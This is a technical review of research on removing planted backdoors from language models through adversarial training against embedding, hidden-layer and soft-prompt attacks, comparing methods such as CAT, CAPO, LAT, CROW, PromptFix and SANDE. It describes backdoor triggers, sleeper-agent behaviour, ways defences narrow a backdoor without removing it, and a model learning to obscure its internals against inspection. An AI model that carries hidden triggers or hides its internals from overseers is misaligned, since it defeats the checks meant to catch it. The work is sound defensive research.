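### CAPO and the preference loss

CAPO, the second algorithm in the paper, keeps the attack but replaces the three losses with one. It adapts preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another relative to a frozen copy of the original model, $f_{\theta_0}$. CAPO first computes the margin

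$$h = \log \frac{f_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{f_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid E(x)+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\tilde{y} \mid x)},$$

and then minimises

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the safe answer has become, and the second does the same for the harmful answer. In the Gemma run $\beta$ was 0.25, which makes the target margin 2. The ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful answer's should then be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as high as in the original model. The loss rises again if the margin overshoots, so the model has no incentive to push the harmful answer's probability ever closer to zero. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the squared loss, which must be a slip, because it would drive the margin away from its target.)

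CAPO attacks only the model being trained and gives the frozen copy the clean prompt, because attacking both made training unstable in an earlier variant. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the loss also keeps the trained model close to the original, which prevents it from learning to refuse everything. CAPO can therefore train without ordinary prompts, although it makes 20 passes through its data, while CAT makes five or fewer.

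### The cost of training

According to *HarmBench*, a full GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on one A100, which is too slow to repeat for every training prompt. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each update, it draws a few and improves them with five GCG steps against the current model. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

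Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per GCG attack, because each GCG step tests 512 candidate strings. CAT and CAPO need 10 forward and 10 backward passes per attack, so GCG takes 128.5 times as many passes in total.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Model updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
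| Seconds per update (Mistral-7B, one A100) | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline figure is that the whole training takes 299 times less computation with CAPO than with R2D2. By the same count, CAT takes about 708 times less than R2D2. Both ratios assume that R2D2 made 2,000 updates with 32 harmful prompts each, a batch size that Xhonneux and colleagues took from R2D2's published code. *HarmBench* reports 500 updates with eight attack prompts each. With those numbers, R2D2 would need about 10 million passes, roughly 19 times as many as CAPO and 44 times as many as CAT. The computation per attack is the same under both sets of numbers.

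Later work confirms that CAT takes little compute. Fu and Wang trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their version of CAT in 13 to 17 minutes each, while *HarmBench* reports 16 hours on eight A100s for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with a single attack step as long as the radius, and found similar gains in robustness but a slightly larger loss of usefulness.

Attacking embeddings saves enough time that training can also include some token attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a later method that combines both kinds of attack and still takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO.

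## Which failures can each kind of attack reach?

Embedding attacks take little compute, but training against them can only remove a backdoor that they reach. Several years before the experiments on backdoored language models, researchers argued that attacks on a model's vectors can reach failures for which developers have no prompt.

### The coverage argument

Some triggers cannot be produced by any prompt attack. Evan Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. An attacker could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write the trigger. But someone might publish the factors after the model is in use, and any input containing them would then make it misbehave.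 The same problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce.

Christiano's solution was to make the attacker's task easier by letting it describe an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of supplying a complete one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and quotes two conditions that Christiano set. If the model behaves badly on some pseudo-input, the attacker must be able to find that pseudo-input easily. The model must also be able to behave well on all pseudo-inputs without too much difficulty. The second condition excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since no model could behave well on those inputs.

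Adam Jermyn's post *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) replaced the description with a direct change to the model's activations. Jermyn's attacker, the Surgeon, doesn't need to find the factors of RSA-2048, only the internal change they would trigger in the model. Casper and colleagues extend this reasoning to failures in general. They argue that hidden layers represent the input in a more compressed and abstract form, so an attacker should be able to activate the parts of the model that cause a failure more easily by changing activations in those layers than by searching for an input.

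The argument has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that training succeeds so well that, for a prompt $x$ and its good answer $y$,

$$\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(g(h(E(x))+\delta),\, y\big) \le c$$

for some small number $c$. The loss is then at most $c$ for every change in $T(x)$, including changes that nobody has tried. If the trigger would change the activations by $\delta^{\text{trig}}$, and $T(x)$ contains $\delta^{\text{trig}}$, the model must behave well when the trigger appears. The developers never need to know what the trigger is.

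For this to work, the attacker has to find the worst change in the set, or one nearly as bad, and training has to make the model behave well under that change. A larger $T(x)$ is more likely to contain the trigger's effect, but it also makes it harder for the model to behave well under every change in the set.

### Do embeddings reach every hidden state?

Every prompt is a sequence of input embeddings, and every sequence of embeddings produces activations at each hidden layer. If perturbations can be any size, an embedding attack can therefore reproduce any prompt of the same length, and a hidden-layer attack can reproduce the activations that any embedding attack causes.

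Prompts cannot reproduce every embedding attack, because most vectors match no real token. Embedding attacks may likewise be unable to reproduce every hidden-layer attack. Casper and colleagues note that the step from one layer to the next typically can't produce every possible output, and conclude that some hidden states correspond to no real input.

But Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that in most modern language models each layer can produce every possible output. These models rescale a vector to a standard size before a block works on it, then add the block's output to the original vector. If $N$ is the rescaling and $f$ is the block, the result is

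$$r(x) = x + f(N(x)).$$

The rescaled vector has limited length, so the block's output does too, and $M$ denotes the output's greatest possible length. To produce a chosen vector $v$, the attacker needs an input $x$ for which $x = v - f(N(x))$. The right-hand side is never longer than $\|v\| + M$, so it maps the ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the input the attacker needs. The same argument works for a whole sequence of vectors and applies to each layer in turn, down to the input embeddings.

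Any set of activations in such a model therefore comes from some sequence of embeddings. Casper and colleagues' conclusion still holds for real prompts, but because tokens are discrete, not because there are activations that no embeddings can produce. The proof doesn't cover models that rescale after the addition, as BERT does.

The equivalence requires the attacker to control the vector at every position, and the proof allows those vectors to be far from any real token. The proof also covers only a fixed sequence. When a model writes an answer, each new token passes through the early layers, where an embedding attack has changed the vectors and a hidden-layer attack has not. The two attacks could therefore give the same first token and then diverge. Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorems do not directly apply to attacks that use prompts and token-by-token generation.

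They also stress that an input can exist without anyone being able to find it. In the RSA-2048 example, some sequence of embeddings must put the model in the same state as the real factors would. But if the model's check for the factors returns the same "no" for almost every input, the attacker has no gradient to follow. An attack on a later layer could change the result of the check in a single step. An embedding attack can therefore be far harder to carry out than a hidden-layer attack, even when both can reach the same failures in theory.

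The theorem also implies that some sequence of embeddings will still produce the bad output however the model is trained. Training against embedding attacks of unlimited size therefore can't stop them all, so trainers need to limit the attack's size, usually with a radius $\varepsilon$.

### What a radius rules out

Imagine that all token embeddings have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The distance between any two of them is

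$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41.$$

Xhonneux and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which is about 28 times too small to turn one token into another. A radius of 0.1 is 14 times too small, and 0.3, the larger value in their paper's appendix, is nearly five times too small. If two token embeddings have equal length, a radius of 0.05 is enough to turn one into the other only if the angle between them is less than 3 degrees.

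In real models, some token embeddings are close together rather than at right angles. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour. It defined distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The median distance was 0.106, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart. The paper's method checks a model's behaviour within a radius of 0.001 or 0.002. Even the closest pair is 30 times too far apart for the smaller radius to reach from one token to the other.

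*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compared word vectors for misspellings, synonyms and antonyms. In its toy classifier, the radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. Neither paper measured a large chatbot, and both used much smaller radii than Xhonneux and colleagues did. Their figures therefore support only the general point that a small radius can exclude even minor changes to the text.

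Many triggers also add tokens. "Current year: 2024", for example, adds ten to the request. An attack that only shifts existing embeddings can't add tokens, however large its radius. In a suffix attack, as Xhonneux and colleagues describe it, the attacker fully controls a fixed number of added tokens but can't change the rest of the prompt. With these restrictions, embedding attacks no longer include all prompt attacks.

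But an attack doesn't have to reproduce the trigger. A bounded attack can change every position at once, whereas replacing a token changes only one. For this reason, *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* warns against using the distance between two words to measure how hard an attack is. With a radius of 0.05, the shifts in an 800-token prompt have the same combined length as one token replacement. Much shorter prompts may be enough if all the shifts push the model in the same direction.

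Suppose the trigger is a single token, and the detector measures how far the vector at each position points in that token's direction. The trigger scores 1, and ordinary tokens at right angles to it score 0. With a radius of 0.05, an attacker can raise each ordinary token's score to 0.05. If the detector adds up the scores, 20 shifted tokens together score as much as the trigger, but if it uses only the highest score, the attacker can't raise the result above 0.05.

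If a model's detector adds up the scores, this attack would provoke the planted behaviour without the trigger, and training against the attack might teach the model to stop producing that behaviour. But the model could also learn to rely on the highest score instead of the sum, which would block the small shifts while leaving the trigger working. Training against embedding attacks can therefore narrow a backdoor without removing it, much as training against discovered prompts can.

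A radius can also keep a hidden-layer attack from reaching a backdoor. In a comment on Jermyn's post, one reader imagined a single activation that is very large when the model has seen the factors of RSA-2048 and very small otherwise. If the Surgeon can change each activation only slightly, it can't directly change this one enough to trigger the backdoor. It would have to make many small changes in earlier layers, which might be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, changing that one activation by 6.4 moves the vector the same distance as changing every number by 0.1.

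Training may also make the switch harder to find. Another reader asked why this training wouldn't push the model to encrypt its internals, and Jermyn agreed that it would push towards internals that are harder to attack. Jermyn hoped the model would become truly robust instead, for example by learning not to act on a harmful thought. Jermyn also proposed starting the training before a model has learned to deceive, and expected it to fail on a model that is already robustly deceptive. Experiments on planted backdoors start the training after the backdoor is in place.

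### Soft prompts as a way to bring out hidden behaviour

A soft prompt adds new positions to the input and usually has no radius. Twelve free vectors in the right place could exactly match the 12-token trigger that Zeng and colleagues planted, or a shorter trigger padded with harmless tokens. The attacker can also elicit the backdoor behaviour with vectors that match no token.

For this reason, soft prompts might reveal behaviour that ordinary red-teaming misses. One explanation for the *Sleeper Agents* result is that the search for prompts was too weak, because a language model writes attack prompts by trial and error, whereas a soft prompt is optimised using the target model's gradient. Schwinn and colleagues similarly argue that embedding attacks can check, with little compute, whether a model still has toxic behaviour or knowledge that it was supposed to have unlearned. They set no limit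 on the size of the attack so that they can see the model's worst-case behaviour.

Researchers could test how reliably soft prompts reveal hidden behaviour by having one team fine-tune a model to show some behaviour only on certain inputs, and another team train soft prompts to elicit it. If the first team could hide a behaviour that no soft prompt recovered, then failing to find a backdoor with soft prompts would be weak evidence that a model has none. It would be much stronger evidence if large soft prompts recovered every hidden behaviour.

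A positive result is also hard to interpret, because free vectors may create a behaviour that the model did not have. Jiang and Haghtalab found input embeddings that made the last layer of GPT-2 spell out a 37-word sentence from a *New York Times* article published in 2025. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and can't have memorised the sentence, so the information must have come from the embeddings. This is an extreme case, since a soft prompt controls only some of the positions, but even ten free vectors leave a lot of room to encode "I HATE YOU".

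A soft prompt that gets a model to write this sentence is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor. Developers could attack a similar model without a backdoor and see whether the attack needs more vectors or steps. They could also fit the soft prompt to one set of requests and try it on others. The evidence is stronger still if the attacker leaves part of the behaviour out of the target. If the attacker optimises the soft prompt to produce only an opening phrase and the model goes on to supply a fact it was supposed to have forgotten, the fact probably came from the model.

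In adversarial training, a false alarm matters less in one respect, because teaching a model not to write "I HATE YOU" does no harm even if the model has no backdoor. But training on a soft prompt that bypasses the backdoor may leave the backdoor in place, as with the suffixes that GCG finds. A stronger attack can worsen this problem, because it can produce the bad answer in more ways that don't involve the trigger.

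### Hidden states that no prompt can produce

Hidden-layer attacks can create behaviour in the same way. Jermyn warned that the method "works too well" without constraints. If developers want a model never to write "kill", the Surgeon can always make it do so by pushing the last layer's activations towards that word, but this is not evidence of how the model would behave on a real input. Jermyn proposed keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change only perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change.

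Casper and colleagues also keep the altered activations within the range that occurs in the same batch without an attack. This excludes extreme values but still allows combinations that no prompt would cause. For example, a hidden layer might contain one activation that is high for French text and another that is high for German. The limit would allow both to reach their highest normal values at once, even if no sentence ever produces that combination.

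Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied this gap for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations at every position. They proved that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as a steered model. A model's length limit allows only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steering vector almost never moves the activations from one such point to another. Even if an attacker chooses a vector that makes the activations match those from a prompt at one position, they almost surely differ at the next.

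The team also looked for matching prompts in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. An algorithm that tries every token at each position recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but found no match for steered activations, even for the first token. Taking the closest token at each position instead usually gave back the original prompt, which produced normal behaviour. This search considered only prompts of the original length. The researchers also placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and answers before a new request. With enough examples the Llama model began to comply, much as it did when steered, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

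The proof concerns only exact matches, which weakens it as an objection to hidden-layer attacks. Even a shift far too small to affect the answer would leave the model in a state that no prompt produces exactly, as would any embedding attack that moves a vector slightly off its token. For a backdoor, it matters more whether the trigger produces a state close enough to the attacked one to set off the same response. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

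Hidden-layer attacks are also used partly because they can reach states that no real prompt produces. Casper and colleagues hope that allowing these states can make up for the gap between the failures developers find and the ones that appear later. But the artificial state has to act on the same weakness as the real trigger, and neither its distance from real prompts nor the attack's success is enough to establish that it does.

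Mishra and colleagues show that success under steering is a poor guide to what prompts can do. They gave chatbots 572 harmful requests and counted how often the models complied under steering and under a simple attack that forces the answer to begin with "Here".

| Model | No attack | Answer starts with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| The same model after LAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

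After LAT, the model resisted the "Here" attack completely but still complied with 91% of requests under steering. Casper and colleagues would not count this as a failure, since they are not defending against attackers who can change the activations. Still, the result shows that training can block one route to harmful answers while leaving another open. For a backdoored model, the most important test is whether the true trigger still works.

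## Does training against embedding attacks remove backdoors?

The most direct evidence comes from Casper and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025; first version 2024). They planted backdoors in language models, then tried to remove them by training with embedding attacks, hidden-layer attacks and random noise. They call training with embedding attacks "adversarial training", but none of their text experiments trained on attacks made of real tokens.

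The researchers first fine-tuned a model on data that contained the backdoors, then fine-tuned it on clean data while applying one of the three perturbations. They added the random noise to a hidden layer and matched its size to that of the hidden-layer attack, to show how much any disturbance of that size would achieve. They repeated the training with several radii and saved the model at several points in each run. They then compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers, which join the best trade-offs each method achieved between ordinary performance and backdoor removal.

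The researchers tried several hidden layers and kept one that performed well. They had no layer to choose for embedding attacks, which gave hidden-layer attacks an advantage.

### Eight mislabelled sentences

One experiment used DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer classifier, to decide whether a text describes someone being injured. The backdoors were eight mislabeled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. Four described injuries but were labeled "non-injurious", and the other four were harmless sentences labeled "injurious", such as "Things went pretty well overall, and everyone turned out ok".

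Attacks on hidden layer 3 beat embedding attacks by only 1.0% on trojan removal, measured by improvement in the area under the Pareto frontier. The underlying score is the chance that the classifier ranks an injurious text above a harmless one. If Casper and colleagues computed this score on just four sentences of each kind, there were 16 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair would change the score by 6.25 percentage points. A 1.0% gap is weak evidence that either method is better. Hidden-layer attacks did best when the trade-off was evenly balanced, but not at every point on the frontier.

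These backdoors are also unusual because the trigger is a whole sentence, and nobody tested whether it changes the label of any other text. Removing such a backdoor means correcting eight memorised mistakes, and clean examples of injuries might help do that with any method.

### The same keywords, opposite results

The experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat comes closer to an ordinary backdoor. Its triggers were eight keywords from "alpha" to "hotel", each paired with a nonsensical sentence. The sentence for "charlie" was "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!" Each pair appeared in 25 training examples.

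The researchers ran this experiment with two datasets. Anthropic-HH contains pairs of chatbot answers, one of which people preferred, and BeaverTails contains answers labelled harmless or harmful. With each dataset, they planted the backdoors using 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then trained on 10,000 desirable ones. The hidden-layer attack acted on layer 4 of 32.

Hidden-layer attacks removed the backdoors better with Anthropic-HH, but embedding attacks did better with BeaverTails, even though the keywords and sentences were the same. Hidden-layer attacks are therefore not always better, even after a search for a good layer. The reason for the difference is hard to identify because the dataset changed both for planting the backdoors and for removing them. The two models may have learned the keywords differently, or the clean data may have interacted differently with the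 attacks. Planting the backdoors with one dataset and removing them with the other would help separate these explanations.

The measure of removal was the model's loss on the nonsensical sentences, which rises as they become less likely. A backdoor can still work after the loss rises. If the loss on every token of a sentence rises from 0.1 to 0.5, each token's probability falls from about 0.90 to 0.61. Each is still the most likely token at its position, so a model that always picks the most likely token would still write the whole sentence.

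### Training that entrenched the backdoor

In some runs, training lowered the loss on the planted sentences, which means it made them more likely. This happened with embedding attacks, hidden-layer attacks and random noise, at certain settings and stopping points. Casper and colleagues compare this to the *Sleeper Agents* result, in which adversarial training on text failed to remove a backdoor.

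Narrowing is a poor explanation for the runs with noise. Random noise isn't aimed at inputs that nearly set off the backdoor, so it gives the model few near misses to learn a sharper detector from. The clean data alone may explain the results of those runs. Casper and colleagues compared only the three perturbations and did no run on clean data alone. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) did test ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. It raised the success rate of one backdoor in Mistral-7B from 92.30% to 99.49% and cut that of another in the same model from 9.28% to 0.57%. They suggest that the small dataset, poor training settings or overfitting may explain the increases.

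An entrenched backdoor here is one whose exact trigger works better than before. Casper and colleagues did not test fragments of the keywords or words similar to them, so their results don't show whether the backdoors also became narrower.

### Why an untargeted attack may miss the backdoor

Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which try to make the desirable answer less likely. For a single token, let $z_k$ be the model's score for token $k$, $p_k$ its probability and $y$ the correct token. The loss is $\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y$, and its gradient is

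$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k \;\; (k \neq y), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1.$$

To raise the loss, the attacker should lower the score of the correct token and raise the others in proportion to their current probabilities. On a clean prompt without "charlie", the word "grapefruit" might have a probability of one in a million, so it gets almost no weight, and most of the weight goes to other words that were already plausible. The attacker changes embeddings instead of scores, so it may still activate the backdoor by chance, but raising the loss does little to steer it there.

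A targeted attack directly increases the probability of the planted token. The gradient of $\log p_{\tilde{y}}$ with respect to that token's score is $1 - p_{\tilde{y}}$, which is close to 1 when the token is unlikely. This gradient is therefore largest when the model is least likely to produce the token.

For this reason, the Llama results provide little evidence about how well targeted embedding attacks would remove a backdoor. Xhonneux and colleagues designed CAT to stop jailbreaks and did not test it on planted backdoors. Casper and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work, and Sheshadri and colleagues then applied them to hidden layers. In a classifier with two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent because there is only one wrong answer to push towards. The DeBERTa attacks were therefore targeted in effect, but the backdoors in those experiments were memorised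 sentences.

### Attacking the agreement between layers

Min and colleagues also use an untargeted embedding attack, but they aim it at the model's internal behaviour and not at its answers. They noticed that a token's vector usually changes smoothly from one layer to the next, whereas a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt changes. Their method, CROW, measures this with a consistency loss. For layer $l$ and a text of $T$ tokens, it is

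$$\mathcal{L}^{(l)}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1 - \cos\big(x_t^{l},\, x_t^{l-1}\big)\Big),$$

which is zero if the vectors keep the same direction. CROW averages this over the layers, shifts the input embeddings one signed step in the direction that raises it, and trains the model to make it small again. An ordinary language loss on the unshifted text preserves the model's abilities. Developers need 100 clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

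The step changes every number in an embedding by 0.1, which is 10,000 times the limit in SMART.

The team tested CROW on backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse harmless requests. They also ran it without the embedding attack, which shows how much the attack adds. These are attack success rates for Llama-2-7B:

| Trigger and behaviour | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Consistency loss only | CROW |
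|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic", insult | 65.00% | 21.70% | 1.59% | 0.53% |
| Three triggers together, insult | 63.33% | 26.13% | 3.21% | 2.08% |
| "BadMagic", refusal | 94.50% | 98.45% | 48.97% | 19.63% |
| Three triggers together, refusal | 82.16% | 46.41% | 18.82% | 2.38% |
| "Discussing OpenAI", refusal | 98.99% | 76.84% | 13.33% | 0.50% |

The consistency loss removed most of the insult backdoors without any attack. The embedding attack helped more with the refusal backdoors, cutting their remaining success rate by more than half in every case. Min and colleagues tried a penalty that only compares the original embeddings with the shifted ones. The "BadMagic" refusal backdoor still had a success rate of 98.00%, probably because neither set of embeddings depends on the layers, so the penalty barely trains them. An embedding attack can therefore help remove a backdoor, but in CROW it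 does so by exposing changes in the hidden layers that training then corrects.

The paper states that CROW consistently brings attack success below 5%, but its results include exceptions. The "BadMagic" refusal is one, and in Llama-2-13B the three triggers together still worked 25.00% of the time. Giving the consistency loss slightly more weight brought the success rate of the "BadMagic" refusal below 3%. But developers who don't know the trigger can't measure the success rate, so they wouldn't know that the weight was too low. The model with the "BadMagic" insult also gave worse answers after CROW than after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 3.80 rather than 5.35 on MT-Bench, which rates chatbot answers out of ten.

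### Imitating the trigger in a classifier

Other methods use soft prompts to imitate the unknown trigger. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, leave the classifier's weights unchanged and put two sets of ten artificial tokens in front of the input. One set, $t$, imitates the trigger, and the other, $p$, is a "fixing prompt" that should cancel its effect. If $y$ is the right label and $y'$ the attacker's label, the method solves

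$$\min_{p}\Big[\, w\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(p \,\|\, E(x)),\, y\big) \;-\; \min_{t}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(p \,\|\, t \,\|\, E(x)),\, y'\big)\Big],$$

where $w$ sets the importance of clean inputs. The inner step looks for the imitation that best produces the wrong label despite the fixing prompt. The outer step then improves the fixing prompt, and the two alternate for 25 rounds. Developers keep $p$ in front of every input from then on. Because the weights don't change, the backdoor is still there, and it would work again without the prompt.

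PromptFix needs as few as two training examples. Defenders can use it without knowing the attacker's label, by running the search for each label and keeping the one that shows the strongest and steadiest signs of a backdoor.

It also doesn't need to know the trigger's position, according to Zhang and colleagues. BERT and similar models add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so a soft token could absorb the difference between two positions and imitate a trigger that belongs elsewhere. But PromptFix builds its imitation trigger as a weighted mixture of real token embeddings, which may not be flexible enough to absorb a position vector. The argument also doesn't carry over to Llama models, which encode position inside their attention blocks instead of adding it to the embeddings.

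Zhang and colleagues tested PromptFix on 100 backdoored DistilBERT classifiers, some of which responded to the trigger only when it appeared in one half of the text. With two training examples, average attack success fell from 91.06% to 15.93%, but accuracy also fell, from 88.4% to 75.92%. They also tested five other kinds of backdoor in BERT, where attack success after PromptFix ranged from 10.31% to 55.92% and was highest for the backdoor triggered by a sentence structure. In a RoBERTa model that answers yes-or-no questions, attack success fell from 99.77% to 29.72%.

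Longer imitations of the trigger removed more of the backdoor. On ten models whose triggers had at least six tokens, training against a single soft token left attack success at 76.04%, while training against ten left it at 20.23%. In the token search by Zeng and colleagues, three-token suffixes also removed much less than twelve-token ones.

PromptFix did worst on a backdoor called SOS, which still worked 72.13% of the time after the fix. The attackers had trained the model to ignore incomplete versions of the trigger, so the backdoor was narrow from the start. Zhang and colleagues think this separates the trigger from similar embeddings, so PromptFix can't remove the backdoor gradually. Like text attacks, embedding attacks can therefore work poorly against narrow backdoors.

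### Imitating the trigger in a chatbot

Zhang and colleagues did not extend PromptFix to models that generate text, for which there may be no single wrong label to target. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by assuming that developers have seen at least part of the planted response. In its main experiments, the trigger "Current year 2023" made a model begin its answer with "You are stupid".

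The SANDE method first optimises a soft prompt, called a parrot prompt, until it makes the model likely to produce the insult. It then freezes the parrot prompt and trains the model to give normal answers when the prompt is present. Unlike PromptFix, SANDE changes the model's weights, and it does not search for a new parrot prompt after the training.

SANDE requires developers to know the planted response, or at least its first token, and assumes that the answer begins with that response. Developers don't need to know the trigger or its position. Li, Chen and colleagues tried the parrot prompt at five positions up to the 20th and found that position made no difference to removal. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues' suffix left a backdoor almost intact when the trigger belonged at the front, even though the suffix was the right length. These results suggest that soft prompts are less sensitive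 to position, but they don't prove it, because the two teams used different backdoors.

SANDE cut attack success from nearly 100% to at most 0.34% in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B. With four other pairs of triggers and responses in Qwen, the highest remaining rate was 1.35%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left attack success at 94.88% or higher, so clean data alone does not explain the result. But when the clean data came from a different dataset than the backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning lowered attack success to 5.66% and 1.15% in the two Llama models, while leaving it above 98% in both Qwen models.

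These tests used the real trigger, which would still have worked if training had only narrowed the backdoor. Training on an imitation of the trigger can therefore remove the real backdoor, even though the imitation consists of vectors that match no token. A control with random vectors in place of the parrot prompt could show whether the vectors have to imitate the trigger at all, but Li, Chen and colleagues do not report one.

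Their success rate also counts only answers that contain the planted response. A model could stop writing the exact phrase and still be hostile. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, found this problem with another defence, circuit breakers. Automatic scoring suggested that circuit breakers disrupted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but when they read the answers, they found that some expressed hatred in other words.

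Knowing the real trigger would still be better. For Llama-2 trained on the OpenOrca dataset, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 47.81 to 43.34 when SANDE had only the first token of the insult, compared with 47.64 when the researchers trained on the real trigger. SANDE also works only if someone has noticed the bad behaviour, and a backdoor that inserts vulnerable code may have no characteristic first token.

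### Larger models and newer methods

The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and CodeLlama models in the CROW experiments appear to be the largest backdoored models on which anyone has tested training with embedding attacks. One backdoor made CodeLlama-13B insert an unwanted line of code, and CROW cut its success rate from 72.97% to 2.99%. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to use a larger model, so it is unknown whether the results hold at much larger sizes.

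Several teams have instead begun planting their own backdoors to imitate an unknown one. Easley and Farquhar give the model a toy backdoor that produces the kind of behaviour they want to remove. They then train the first third of the layers to produce new internal representations that trigger this behaviour, and the middle third to make these representations resemble those of ordinary requests. In Gemma 2 9B, this removed an insecure-code backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, and the model's code became as secure as that of a model without the backdoor. Easley and Farquhar used embedding attacks only to test resistance to jailbreaks. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a simpler version, which plants a backdoor and then removes it, as Bouger and colleagues suggest.

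SANDE fits artificial vectors to an existing backdoor, while these methods fit a new backdoor to tokens that the developers choose. Both approaches require developers to guess what the hidden behaviour looks like. CROW does not require this guess, but Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) note in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that the success of both CROW and BEEAR varies between models and types of backdoor. Their own method edits the weights directly. On average, it reduced attack success more than the defences they compared it with, but it only works once developers have found the trigger.

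## Do attacks on hidden layers remove backdoors more reliably?

Casper and colleagues compared embedding attacks with untargeted attacks on hidden layers, and in their language models each hidden-layer attack acted on a single layer. Two other methods from 2024, targeted LAT and BEEAR, push the hidden layers towards the bad behaviour. Both made backdoors much weaker without knowledge of the trigger. But neither team tried the same attack on the input embeddings, so attacking hidden layers may not be the reason the methods worked.

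### Targeted attacks at four depths

Sheshadri and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) developed targeted LAT because untargeted attacks don't use what developers know about a failure. Their attacker computes a separate attack for each prompt, adding vectors to the residual stream at every position in the prompt but not in the answer. They found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the model, each with its own radius. In the backdoor experiments, these were layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, a 50-token prompt gives the attacker 50 × 4,096 × 4 = 819,200 numbers to adjust.

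Targeted LAT is an addition to some other training method. For backdoors, that method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard form of preference training. It uses the same margin $h$ between the harmless and the harmful answer as CAPO, except that here $\delta$ stands for the changes at all four layers. The attacker and the trainer pull the margin in opposite directions:

$$\text{attacker: } \min_{\delta}\; -\log \sigma\big(-\beta h(\delta)\big), \qquad \text{trainer: } \min_{\theta}\; -\log \sigma\big(\beta h(\delta)\big).$$

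The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the margin. The trainer also runs attack-free DPO on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers, which keeps the model useful.

Developers therefore need examples of the kind of answer they want to prevent. Sheshadri and colleagues took theirs from a public dataset of human preferences rather than sampling them from the backdoored model with its trigger present. They describe this as knowing the bad response only vaguely.

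### Five backdoors from a competition

The test models came from a public competition in which teams searched for hidden triggers. The organisers had planted the backdoors during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They poisoned the ratings to reward harmful answers whenever a trigger was present. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the backdoors with the competition's reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. The table shows the average scores with the true trigger in the prompt. The last two columns are for training that also included approximate triggers.

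| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | -12.100 | -12.710 | 1.556 | -12.740 | 2.430 |
| A string of digits and symbols | -12.900 | -8.711 | 2.657 | -4.176 | 3.750 |
| SpyL4bb | -6.950 | -1.272 | 2.782 | 0.587 | 3.383 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | -4.590 | -4.343 | 0.001 | -4.036 | 0.690 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | -10.100 | -4.343 | 2.516 | -4.414 | 2.973 |
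| Mean | -9.3 | -6.3 | 1.9 | -5.0 | 2.6 |

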